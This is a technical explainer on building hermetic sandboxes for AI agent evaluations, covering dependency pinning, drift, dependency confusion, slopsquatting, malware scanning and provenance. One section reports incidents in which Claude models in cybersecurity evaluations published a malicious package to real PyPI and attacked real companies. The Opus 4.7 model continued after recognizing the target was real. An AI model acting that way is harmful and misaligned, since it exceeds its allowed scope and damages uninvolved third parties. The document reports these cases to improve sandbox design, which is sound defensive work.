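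The remedy is to test with empty caches and the network blocked. VirtusLab adds that the test should fail if anything tries to reach the public internet, even if the build then succeeds using an internal copy. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) applies a similar rule to the AI agent that builds its test environments. The agent has network access while it defines an image, but nothing may download files after the build, and the tests run offline. For each tool the task might need, the agent has to give a verdict, such as that it has installed the tool, that the tests don't need it, or that no installation would work offline.

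Some inputs are outside the image. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-model company Poolside, lists many repairs to the benchmarks it used. One test relied on a page at w3.org that had started refusing requests. Eight tasks contacted httpbin.org, a public site for testing web software, which could fail under heavy load. Poolside ran a local substitute and kept the public site as a fallback, which a hermetic version would not have. In another task, every package was correct, but the operating-system kernel under Poolside's sandbox did not handle a closed connection the way a test required. Pinning the image by digest would not have prevented this failure, because containers share the kernel of the machine they run on.

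### Nix and Bazel

Nix and Bazel extend pinning beyond one language's packages. In Nix, a package manager, each package's recipe names all its inputs, including the compiler and system libraries. Nix hashes those inputs and includes the hash in the path where it stores the result, so a package built with a different compiler gets a different path. On Linux, Nix normally blocks network access during a build, except for downloads whose hash the recipe specifies. An operator who pins one revision of the Nix package collection therefore pins the recipes for everything from the C library upward.

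Malka and colleagues recommend considering functional package managers, a family that includes Nix, as an alternative to Dockerfiles. They cite recent experiments that support claims about these tools' reproducibility, and note that the tools can produce images that run in Docker.

Bazel, Google's build tool, can also treat compilers as declared inputs. Its `vendor` command copies a project's outside dependencies into a local directory for offline use. VirtusLab lists several limits. The copy covers only the parts of the project and the settings the operator selected. It leaves out dependencies whose rules inspect the host machine, and a new version of Bazel may require a new copy. If part of the copy is out of date, Bazel prints a warning and tries to fetch the current version from the internet.

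Nix and Bazel both take considerable work to adopt, and neither controls what an agent does during the run. An agent in a sandbox built with Nix can still run `pip install`, and pip will query whatever registry it can reach. A team that already uses Nix or Bazel can build its sandbox image with it and use ordinary lockfiles to choose which packages go on the mirror. For other teams, storing a finished image and requesting it by digest gives much of the benefit for far less effort. But a stored image is hard to inspect or update, and if it needs a security fix years later, the old Dockerfile may no longer build.

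### Evidence of drift

Old Dockerfiles often fail to build. Malka and colleagues repeated 5,298 image builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, only 72 percent still produced an image. Missing base images accounted for just 43 of the 1,462 failures. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tried to build images from 2,000 GitHub projects that contained a Dockerfile and succeeded for 56 percent. This rate is probably lower partly because nobody had checked that those Dockerfiles ever worked.

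A rebuild can succeed and still produce different software. Malka and colleagues compared the packages in 1,096 rebuilt images with those in the originals, and only 70 images had every package at the same version. In half of the images, at least 22.6 percent of the packages had changed. For an evaluation, this may be worse than a failed build, because changed packages can go unnoticed.

The study also gives some reason to doubt partial pinning. Following the usual advice for Dockerfiles, which includes naming package versions, explained only about 5 percent of the variation in whether images still built and 12 percent of the variation in exact package versions. Other factors may have blurred the result, according to the study. A plausible explanation is that naming a few versions leaves transitive dependencies free to change. The study didn't test complete lockfiles with hashes, so it doesn't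 show that those fail.

New versions of dependencies often break working code. Fujii and colleagues ran the tests of Python projects twice, first with dependencies from the date of the code and then with those available on 31 July 2025. Of the projects that passed the first time, 36.8 percent failed at least one test the second time, although their own code had not changed. One project called a function that pandas, a data-analysis library, had since removed. The figure overstates the effect of packages alone, because the Python version often changed too and the count includes some timeouts. In a checked sample of 100 projects, the largest group of errors came from 35 libraries that caused one error each, so pinning only the popular libraries would miss many of the problems.

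Language packages also seem to cause most Dockerfile failures. *Taming the Drift* (2026) sorted 1,040 causes of broken Dockerfiles and put 65.4 percent under application dependencies and builds, and 15.1 percent under the system and its environment. The larger category includes build errors that a lockfile wouldn't prevent. Missing system packages accounted for 77 cases, and a Python or JavaScript lockfile wouldn't have supplied those packages.

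Agent benchmarks have the same problem. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) names "dependency version drift" as a major challenge in setting up old projects. Different snapshots of the same project may need different libraries, so the benchmark uses a separate environment for each snapshot, saved as an image. SWE-Gym, an earlier benchmark that set up its environments by hand, took over 200 hours of manual work.

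Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, which its creators reviewed extensively before release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of the tasks still needed repair within months. In 12 of them, something outside the task had changed, such as a package version, a web page or an online service. Poolside separately fixed dependency drift in nine Terminal-Bench tasks. It also stored copies of all outside dependencies for seven others, mainly because running the benchmark at scale kept hitting the download limits of public registries. A mirror would remove that problem as well.

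After the 28 repairs, individual agents' scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and their rankings by up to three places. Five tasks whose tests had rejected valid solutions accounted for about 63 percent of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks, so drift was not the main reason. The study is good evidence that drift breaks tasks, but because it doesn't isolate the effect of drift on scores, it provides only weak evidence of how much drift distorts rankings.

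Pins can also preserve a mistake. Poolside found a task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, whose image pinned setuptools 68.0.0. That version printed a warning that made the grading program mark correct answers as failures, so Poolside had to pin version 58.0.0 instead. Operators should run the task's known correct solution before accepting a lockfile. BeyondSWE runs the relevant tests five times and discards tasks with unstable results.

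Buchanan and colleagues also rerun the reference solution to find drift after release. The cheaper AI models they tried as auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, whereas a rerun exposes any change that breaks the solution. It won't expose a change that only makes the task easier. If C 1.6 fixes the bug that an agent was supposed to work around, the reference solution still passes, and only comparing the installed files with the lockfile will reveal the change.

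## How are private package names kept from being claimed on public registries?

A resolver with access to two registries may select a package from the wrong one, and the lockfile then preserves that selection. Dependency confusion is possible because each registry keeps its own list of names, so a stranger can publish a package on PyPI under the same name as a company's private one.

### Birsan's 2021 report

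Alex Birsan, a security researcher, made the problem widely known in February 2021. He collected the names of companies' private packages, many of which had leaked through files on public websites, and uploaded packages under those names to the public registries for JavaScript, Python and Ruby. According to Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*, the companies' installers fetched his packages and ran their code because they had higher version numbers than the private ones.

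Birsan's code reached 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Netflix and Tesla, according to CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack*. AppleInsider's *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack* reports that the code ran on several machines on Apple's internal network. Companies paid him more than $130,000 for reporting the flaw, according to Willison (2021) in *10th February 2021*.

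The behavior was already known. Brabban notes in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url* that pip's version of the problem is listed in the public catalog of software flaws as CVE-2018-20225, rated high severity, and that pip's maintainers have refused to change it. They have a reason not to, because some projects depend on combining registries. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, publishes builds for particular graphics chips on its own registry and expects users to get everything else from PyPI.

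PyTorch had an internal package called torchtriton that was meant to come only from its own registry, but nobody had claimed the name on PyPI. In December 2022, an attacker claimed it and published a malicious version there (Stufft, 2023, *PEP 708*).

### A private 1.4.0 and a public 99.0.0

Suppose a task requires `D>=1.4`, where D is a private package. The company's registry holds only D 1.4.0, but a stranger has published D 99.0.0 on PyPI. If the operators resolve dependencies on a machine that can reach both registries, the version they get depends on how the installer combines the two.

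| Rule | Private registry listed first | PyPI listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Pool both registries and take the highest version | 99.0.0 | 99.0.0 |
| Use the first registry that has the name | 1.4.0 | 99.0.0 |
| Use the first registry that has a suitable version | 1.4.0 | 99.0.0 |
| Take D only from the private registry | 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 |
| Stop if both registries have the name | Error | Error |

pip follows the first rule when someone adds a registry with `--extra-index-url`. uv follows the second by default, and Astral gives dependency confusion as the reason. uv also offers the first and third rules, under the names `unsafe-best-match` and `unsafe-first-match`.

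*PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024) calls the pooled search "version priority" and the ordered search "index priority" (Python's documents often call a registry an index). Its definition of index priority matches the third rule, which is weaker than uv's default. Suppose the task's author changes the requirement to `D>=1.5` before a colleague has uploaded version 1.5 to the private registry. With its default rule, uv finds the name in the private registry, stops searching and reports an error. Under the third rule, the installer finds no suitable version there, so it moves on to PyPI and takes 99.0.0.

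An installer moves on to the next registry if the private version is too old, if the file is for the wrong kind of processor or version of Python, or if its author has withdrawn it. When pip can't reach a registry, it prints a warning and continues with the others, so a brief outage of the private registry could bring in a public package. Sarahan argues that installers with index priority should stop when they can't reach a registry, unless the user has said otherwise.

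Pinning D to 1.4.0 by version alone excludes 99.0.0 but doesn't solve the problem, because the stranger can also publish a 1.4.0. The stranger also controls the public package's declared requirements, so once the resolver chooses that package, the stranger can bring in any number of others.

### Locking the wrong package

If the operators let pip pool the registries and then save the result, the lockfile contains D 99.0.0 and its hash. Strict hash checking then enforces the mistake, as it would have with the compromised axios release. Stufft objects to relying on hashes alone because the choice between registries then falls to whichever tool collected the hashes.

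The mistake is hard to see afterward because a lockfile in the format pip reads doesn't have to record which registry a file came from. A reviewer would probably question a jump from 1.4.0 to 99.0.0, but 1.4.1 would also have been chosen over the private version, and it looks like an ordinary bug fix. Sarahan recommends that lockfiles and installer caches record the registry of origin, because two registries can offer different files under the same file name.

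Operators can catch the error by comparing each private package's hash in the lockfile with the hash of the file on the private registry. If they differ, operators should correct the registry rule, then clear the installer's cache, delete the lockfile entry and resolve again. Resolving again without these steps may change nothing, since some resolvers prefer the versions already in a lockfile. If operators built the stranger's package from source, its code has run on their machine, which they should treat as compromised.

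### Comparing the defenses

The simplest defense is to give the installer a single internal registry that holds both the private packages and approved copies of the public ones. In pip, this means using `--index-url`, which replaces PyPI, instead of `--extra-index-url`, which adds a registry alongside PyPI. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* lists this change among the remedies for the 2021 case.

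It works only if the internal registry doesn't combine private and public names itself. GitLab's *Dependecy Confusion via Lookup Request Forwarding to PyPi.org* describes how GitLab's own package registry forwarded requests for unknown packages to PyPI by default, and how its web pages suggested an install command with `--extra-index-url`. The report proposed changing both. With forwarding on, D 1.4.0 is safe while it is on the registry, but if someone deletes D or misspells its name in a requirements file, the request goes to PyPI.

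Stufft objects that most Python users don't want to run a server just to install packages safely. Operators of a disconnected mirror already run one, and the agent's installer can reach only that mirror, so their remaining risk is in the resolve stage.

Operators can use an exclusion rule to stop the internal registry from fetching certain names from PyPI. The rule is easy to write if all the company's private packages start with the same prefix. Otherwise someone has to list them one by one, and a forgotten name is unprotected. A list of the public names that the registry may fetch is safer, because leaving a name off produces an error. This list takes more work for a company with thousands of dependencies, but an evaluation task usually has few enough for operators to review them all.

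Tying each private package to a fixed registry gives the right result regardless of version numbers or the order in which registries are listed. Pipenv, another Python installer, used to search several registries without recording which package belonged to which. According to Pipenv's *Package Indexes*, it deprecated that for security reasons in favor of a stated registry for each package. uv also lets users assign a package to a registry. Operators need to cover transitive dependencies as well, since a rule for `torch` alone would not have protected `torchtriton`. A pattern such as `torch*` covers both, but it also matches other authors' public packages with that prefix. Those would then fail to install, which is inconvenient but safe.

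npm has a convenient form of this rule. An npm package can belong to a scope, a prefix such as `@company/` that one user or organization can claim on the public registry. A single line of configuration sends every request in that scope to the private registry. Scopes do not prevent dependency confusion on their own, according to Stufft, because the same scope can exist on two registries with different owners. They make the fixed-registry rule much easier to write. A company that uses a scope only privately should still claim it on the public registry, in case a laptop or build machine lacks the configuration.

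The last option is to register the private names publicly with placeholder packages. This protects every machine, even if its owner has never heard of dependency confusion. However, it reveals the names, and the company has to secure the account that owns them. Some names are too generic to register. PyPI may also remove a placeholder, because its policy on disputed names, PEP 541, treats an empty package with no function as name squatting. Stufft suggests that owners consider registering their names early, but he describes the resulting projects as needless and warns that registries may forbid them.

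A fixed-registry rule at the resolve stage and a single mirror during the run together protect agent runs from this problem. Placeholders are worth adding when a name has already leaked, mainly to protect the company's other machines.

### The state of Python's proposals

Python's developers have tried to protect people who haven't configured any of this. They discuss such changes in numbered design documents called Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs).

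Stufft's PEP 708 would have made installers stop with an error by default whenever two registries offered the same package name. A registry could prevent the error by declaring that its copy of a project tracked the original elsewhere. The project's owner could also list all the registries that carried it, and an installer would combine them only if every registry gave the same list. An attacker who controlled the name on only one registry couldn't make the lists match. Users could also skip the check by specifying which registry to use for a package. In the example, pip would have found D on both registries with no declaration linking them and refused to install either copy.

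PEP 708 won provisional acceptance in 2023, on condition that PyPI, a second registry and pip all implemented it, but only PyPI did. According to Moore's *Proposal* (2026), which recommended dropping PEP 708, no installer had adopted it after nearly three years, and its existence had stalled other work on the problem. A PyPI administrator reported that of 880 entries project owners had made in the new field, 813 pointed to a source-code page and only 13 pointed to another registry. Seven of those 13 came from one user, and most of the rest were broken links. Moore formally rejected PEP 708 in spring 2026.

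The idea failed mainly because it needed registries to publish the information and installers to read it, and neither benefited from acting first. Stufft accepted the outcome but still thought the idea was good.

Moore hopes index priority will do better because each installer can add it independently. uv already has it, and pip's developers plan to add it. PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) doesn't list it among the highlights of pip 26.2, however. Sarahan's PEP 766, which would give the two search methods standard names, was still a draft in August 2026 and doesn't require installers to change.

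Stufft also described drawbacks of index priority in PEP 708. Users have to list the registries in the right order, and pip can read them from several places, including configuration files and environment variables. If the order is wrong, the installer silently installs the wrong package. A trusted registry can also start offering a name that the user had been getting from a registry further down the list. Under PEP 708, the installer would have reported an error in these cases.

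The draft *PEP 752* (Lev, 2024) proposes letting organizations reserve a package name prefix for future uploads. A company that reserved `company-` would no longer need a placeholder for each private package, because nobody else could create a new PyPI project whose name started that way. *PEP 755* (Lev, 2024), also a draft, sets out how PyPI would grant these reservations. Only organization accounts could apply, and paying organizations would get priority. The prefix should normally be more than three characters long, identify its owner and already be in use. Packages that other people had already published under the prefix would stay, with a warning mark if the owner had closed the prefix to outsiders.

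Requiring a prefix to be in use could exclude a company whose packages are all private, although reviewers would be more lenient with paying organizations. One participant in the *PEP 752* discussion opposed putting corporations in a tier above volunteers and wanted namespaces for every user instead. PEP 752 was still a draft in June 2026 and PEP 755 was still a draft in September, so operators can't yet rely on either.

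### The package that Claude published

Some package names have no owner because they appear only in a document. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what happened when an agent found one.

Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The scenario included instructions telling a fictional company's new developers to install a Python package from PyPI, but no such package existed. Claude reasoned that the company's systems would install a package published under that name, so it wrote a malicious one and uploaded it to the real PyPI.

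The sandbox should not have had internet access, and Claude was told in its instructions that it had none. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment Claude was using, and neither company knew. Early in the run, Claude noted that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered.

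The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time it ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner at a security company that installs Python packages to check them for malware. The package stole the company's credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure. Nobody at the company had chosen the package, and Claude hadn't known the company existed. A scenario author therefore can't assume that a package is harmless just because nobody outside the exercise has heard of its name.

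Anthropic found the incident by reviewing old runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and identified three incidents, involving six runs and three Claude models. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is a poor estimate of the risk from an unclaimed package name, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the scenarios contained one. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

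Another of the three incidents also began with an invented name. Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model eventually recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

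Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it also says that the lengths Claude went to to publish the package fell short of ideal behavior. The operational failure matters more for sandbox design, because an agent told to attack a fictional company had a plausible reason to think that everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

Index priority would not have helped here. Dependency confusion normally involves a public and a private package, and a registry rule can favor the private one. In this scenario there was no private package, and the instructions named PyPI as the source, so an installer restricted to PyPI would still have installed Claude's package.

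### Checking invented names

Scenario authors should look up every invented package name on the public registries before a run, including names in setup guides, requirements files, import lines and the code of the fictional company's own programs. They should compare names the way the registry does, since PyPI ignores capitalization and treats hyphens and underscores as the same. Company names and web domains need checking too. Authors can easily avoid domain conflicts by using endings such as `.example`, which internet standards reserve for fictional use, but PyPI has no reserved prefix of that kind.

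A private package name carries risk whether or not it is already taken on PyPI. An agent that can reach PyPI may install a stranger's package if the name is taken, and if it is free, the agent or anyone else who sees the scenario can claim it. A name can also look free when it isn't. A developer in the *PEP 752* discussion described one whose PyPI page returned "not found", although someone had apparently reserved it without publishing anything. Since a free name can be taken the day after a check, scenario authors should repeat the check before each new batch of runs.

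A better solution is for the scenario's author to write a small, harmless version of the fictional package and for the operators to put it on the mirror. The setup instructions then work inside the sandbox and name the internal registry as the source. If the missing package is the weakness the exercise is about, the author can include a simulated public registry that accepts uploads, so the agent can carry out the attack without affecting anyone. Each run needs its own copy of that registry, or agents in different runs could leave each other messages on it.

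Operators have to block publishing as well as downloading. Some sandboxes allow connections to PyPI so that agents can install packages. A firewall rule that permits this also lets agents reach PyPI's account pages, because PyPI serves them from the same web address as its package lists. Keeping publishing credentials out of the sandbox isn't enough, because an agent can get a PyPI account during a run, as Claude did. The sandbox should have no route to any public registry, and the mirror should refuse uploads. A test from inside the sandbox before the first run would have revealed the open connection.

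Anthropic suggests that Claude would probably not have gone online if its instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Operators should write such instructions because they take almost no effort, but they can't replace blocking the connection.

### Names that language models invent

Language models can also write code that uses packages that don't exist. The invented names may sound right for the job or combine two real names. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can register them and wait for someone to install one, a practice known as slopsquatting.

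In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the recommended packages. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages from commercial models didn't exist, and 21.7 percent of those from openly available models. The researchers found 205,474 different invented names. They then took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, and 43 percent of the names came back every time. The attack is practical because an attacker can query the same model and see which names recur.

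The models in that study are several generations old, so its results are a poor guide to current rates. A current agent may invent fewer names, and it can look a name up before installing it. But a lookup shows only that a package exists, so it doesn't protect against a name that an attacker has registered.

A disconnected mirror returns an error for an invented package name, whereas a pull-through proxy would fetch the package if an attacker had registered that name. Operators who use a mirror are still exposed if a language model writes a task's dependency list, as some benchmark builders now have it do. An invented name can then enter at the resolve stage, and if an attacker has registered it, the lockfile will record the attacker's file and its hash.

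A person should therefore confirm each unfamiliar name before the resolver runs, using a source other than the model, such as the documentation of the project that needs the package. A waiting period for new releases helps only against names that an attacker registered recently.

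## What does scanning find, and what does it miss?

A lockfile that lists the right packages can still list harmful files. Operators can run four kinds of check on the files before copying them to the mirror, and each uses different evidence.

| Check | What it reads | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability matching | Package names and versions | Someone has publicly reported a problem in this version | It misses problems that nobody has reported |
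| Static search | The code, without running it | The code contains patterns that are common in malware | Harmless code often contains the same patterns, and disguised malware may not |
| Execution in an isolated analyzer | The package's behavior when it runs | The package did something suspicious during the test | Malware may stay inactive until the test is over |
| Provenance attestation | A signed record of how the file was built | The file came from a particular repository and build system | A compromised build produces a genuine record |

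### Matching against known problems

A vulnerability is an unintentional flaw in code that an attacker could exploit. When someone reports one, a public advisory lists the package and the affected versions. A scanner compares these with the lockfile, so it doesn't need to open the packages.

Advisories cover malicious releases too. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counted 4,229 malicious versions of 1,654 established npm packages in GitHub's advisory database. But an advisory appears only after someone has found the malware. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, and the advisory came more than two hours after PyPI had blocked the downloads.

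Scanning an old task usually produces many matches, since a project pinned to 2022 versions has four years of reported flaws. Most matter little in a sealed sandbox. The flaws to fix first are in software that runs outside the sandbox or with more privileges than the agent, such as the mirror's server or the program that grades the task.

### Searching code and running it

Malicious and harmless packages call the same functions. For example, a line that starts another program could belong to a build script or a backdoor, and a scanner has to infer which. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular packages with no known malware. The table shows six of the results, with false alarm rates calculated from the study's figures.

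| Detector | Method | Malicious versions found | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| Packj, trace mode | Runs the package and records its behavior | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Rules that trace sensitive data to the network | 89.9% | 2.5% |
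| GENIE | Rules that demand several pieces of evidence | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |

IntelGuard and SocketAI both used GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI instructed the model to challenge its own suspicions, and the model often withdrew correct ones. Newer models may do better with either method.

The malware in this test was fairly easy to find, since 80 percent of it used no evasion techniques. The test may also favor GuardDog, because the experts who confirmed the malicious samples looked mainly at places that GuardDog and one other tool had flagged.

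Detectors do worse on new packages. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) report that an early version of their detector found about 95 percent of the malware in a test dataset but 69 percent on a live feed from PyPI, with the false alarm rate set at 1 percent for both. They then retrained it and ran it for 37 days on about 91,800 new uploads, 216 of them known to be malicious.

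| False alarm setting | Malicious packages found | Harmless packages flagged | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 81 | 53% |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 781 | 19% |
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 9,152 | 2% |

Montaruli and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company uses, which is closer to an evaluation operator's situation. At the 10 percent setting, it raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, or 2.9 percent of the releases. None of the releases was known to be malicious, so this test can't measure the detection rate.

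*MalGuard* (2025) reports fewer false alarms. Its detector flagged 144 of 64,348 new PyPI uploads, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. Most of the other 31 were harmless test demos, and six were pranks. The researchers reviewed only the flagged packages, so nobody knows how many malicious ones the detector missed.

Running a package can reveal what disguised code does, though it takes more computing than a static search, as *Pack-A-Mal* (2025) notes. The analyzer can observe only the code that runs during the test. *PyFEX* (2026) found that more than 22 percent of the malicious Python packages it studied checked their environment before acting, to avoid sandboxes and debuggers. Other malware waits until the analysis has ended, according to *DySec* (2025). The malicious code may also be in a part of the package that the analyzer never calls. In 38 of the 92 packages that Montaruli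 and colleagues' detector caught at its strictest setting, the malicious code was outside the two files that Python normally runs at installation and import.

### A base-rate example

Suppose a task's lockfile lists 400 packages. One package in 10,000 is malicious, and the scanner detects 90 percent of malicious packages and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. These numbers are only illustrative. On average the lockfile contains 0.04 malicious packages, of which the scanner finds 0.036. It also flags about four harmless packages. The probability that a flagged package is malicious is therefore

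0.036 / (0.036 + 4.0) ≈ 0.009, or about 0.9 percent.

Reviewers would have to examine about 112 flagged packages, from 28 such lockfiles, to find one malicious package. At half an hour each, that would take 56 hours. After a hundred false alarms, a reviewer may well approve the next package out of habit. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports false alarm rates of 15 to 30 percent for current PyPI detection systems and warns that alert fatigue leads organizations to turn their tools off. PyPI tried malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms, according to Montaruli and colleagues.

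The scan is still useful. In the example, the chance that the lockfile contains at least one malicious package is about 4 percent, and removing every flagged package cuts it to about 0.4 percent. Removing four harmless packages could break the task, but operators can often choose older versions that the scanner doesn't flag. They should also record each approval under the file's hash, so reviewers don't examine the same file again for the next task.

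Reviewing only the packages that two scanners both flag can reduce the work. If two scanners with these error rates made mistakes independently, about 45 percent of the packages both flagged would be malicious, but the pair would miss 19 percent of the malware instead of 10 percent. In practice, the same suspicious-looking function often triggers both scanners, so their mistakes are not independent. The best combination in Guo and colleagues' test was 97.2 percent accurate, compared with 96.3 percent for IntelGuard alone.

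The share of malicious packages matters as much as the scanner's accuracy. About 1 in 425 packages was malicious in Montaruli and colleagues' live feed, where anyone could upload anything. The share should be far lower among the established libraries that most tasks need.

### What provenance proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the repository and automated build that produced a file. It protects well against impostors, because a stranger who publishes a package under a company's private name can't produce an attestation that names the company's repository. But many legitimate packages have no attestation. Santos-Grueiro found attestations for 51 percent of the popular npm packages in his samples, so requiring them would exclude about half.

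On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised 84 files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and all of them had valid attestations. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers used a cache shared between jobs to get their code into TanStack's official build, where it stole the build's short-lived publishing credential. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and build process. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers, not its own alerts. Three weeks later, someone used a Red Hat employee's stolen GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious npm packages, again with valid provenance, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

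According to SLSA, npm's attestations show only that a hosted service ran the build. SLSA's stricter Build Level 3 also requires that builds can't influence each other or reach the signing key, which would have stopped the TanStack attack. An independent party can also rebuild the package from source on separate machines. If the build is reproducible, a compromised package will differ from the rebuilt copy, unless the malicious code was already in the source.

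Installers can also compare a release's provenance with that of earlier releases, as Deno's `no-downgrade` policy does. Santos-Grueiro tested a similar policy in pnpm on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The policy flagged 17, all from the five attacks on packages that already had provenance. He concludes that the attackers behind 15 of those 17 had enough access to add the missing evidence and pass the check.

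The policy also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. A single release of semver, a widely used library, caused 14 of these blocks. A maintainer had published that release by hand to fix a security flaw. A drop in provenance is therefore a good reason to look at a release more closely, but weak evidence that it is malicious.

### How attackers' releases of LiteLLM and axios were found

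PyPI received its first report about the malicious LiteLLM versions 1 hour and 19 minutes after their upload, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. By then, people had downloaded those versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs had no pinned version and fetched the newest one.

Researchers discovered the malware partly by luck. A bug in it crashed a machine at the firm FutureSearch, and researchers there noticed, according to the security company Integrity360. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that LiteLLM had arrived on the machine as a transitive dependency of a code editor plugin. The person who reported the malware to PyPI used Claude to investigate, and confirmed the malicious code with a fresh download in an isolated container (Willison, 2026).

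A rule against source packages would not have helped. Coopersmith (2026) warned in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* that one malicious version was a wheel containing a file that ran every time Python started, even if the program didn't import LiteLLM.

In the axios attack a week later, a scanner found the malware early, but the first malicious release stayed available for almost three hours. Solar Designer (2026) quotes the maintainer's timeline in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. The first malicious release appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and the second at about 01:00, when outsiders first noticed the compromise. Users reported it on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used the maintainer's stolen account to delete the reports. npm removed both versions at 03:15.

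*Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*, by the security company Tenable, reports that an automated scanner from another company, Socket, flagged the malicious dependency at 00:05, 16 minutes before the first axios release that used it. Operators who checked the scanner's results could have avoided the package, while those who waited for npm to remove it were exposed for another three hours.

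Operators should scan the downloaded archive as well as the installed folder. The axios malware left a clean-looking folder, and the United Nations University warns that neither `npm audit` nor manual inspection would reveal the compromise afterward.

### Waiting before installing

A waiting period for new releases, also called a cooldown, gives other people time to find malware and the registry time to remove it. The 41 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's data stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them and a seven-day wait 40; the removal time of the remaining one is unknown. The data include only attacks that somebody discovered, so they leave out malware that goes unnoticed for months, which would pass any practical waiting period.

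Renovate, a tool that proposes dependency updates, began delaying them in 2019 because npm authors could withdraw a release within 72 hours, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). Supply-chain attacks led several package managers to add waiting periods in 2025 and 2026. Deno now waits 24 hours by default, and Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, waits three days, as Willison (2026) noted in September. pnpm 11 waits one day by default but still installs a newer release if no older one meets the version requirement, unless users set the waiting period themselves.

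The main drawback of delaying new releases is that security fixes also arrive late. Dependabot and Renovate therefore skip the wait for security updates by default, according to PyPI. A week's delay rarely matters for packages inside a sealed sandbox, and few evaluation tasks need a just-released library. The mirror's server and other software outside the sandbox need fixes sooner.

Exceptions should name an exact version. pnpm's provenance policy blocked axios 0.30.3, a genuine release. Santos-Grueiro points out that exempting all of axios in response would also have let in the attacker's 0.30.4.

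In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that waiting to install a new release works only because other people install it first and get hacked. He proposes that registries hold every new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. Holding releases at the registry would protect everyone, including people who have never configured their installer.

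In a forum thread about the article, someone who had recommended waiting periods in an early post replied that security companies have a financial incentive to scan new releases quickly, so nobody has to be a victim first. The axios case supports this reply, since Socket's scanner detected the malware in about six minutes. But the LiteLLM malware was found on a machine it had infected, which supports Paterson. Operators can't create a queue at PyPI, but they can scan packages during the wait and report what they find, so that others also benefit from the delay.

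### Protecting the scanner

The LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy and also stored the project's PyPI publishing credentials, so attackers who had compromised Trivy could read those credentials and publish malicious versions of LiteLLM. Because a scanner is third-party software, operators should pin it by hash like any other package and wait before updating it.

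A scanner also handles hostile files by design. An analyzer that runs packages will eventually run malware, and even a static scanner may have a flaw that a malicious archive can exploit. The scanning machine should therefore hold no credentials. The security company whose scanner ran Claude's package from PyPI lost credentials that the scanner could reach.

A safe arrangement tests each package in a fresh virtual machine that operators delete afterward. The machine receives the package file and returns only a short result. It can't write to the mirror, because malware could use that access to approve itself. A separate program, which never runs the packages, copies the approved files to the mirror by hash. Vulnerability matching needs only the lockfile, so it can run on another machine that downloads new advisories.

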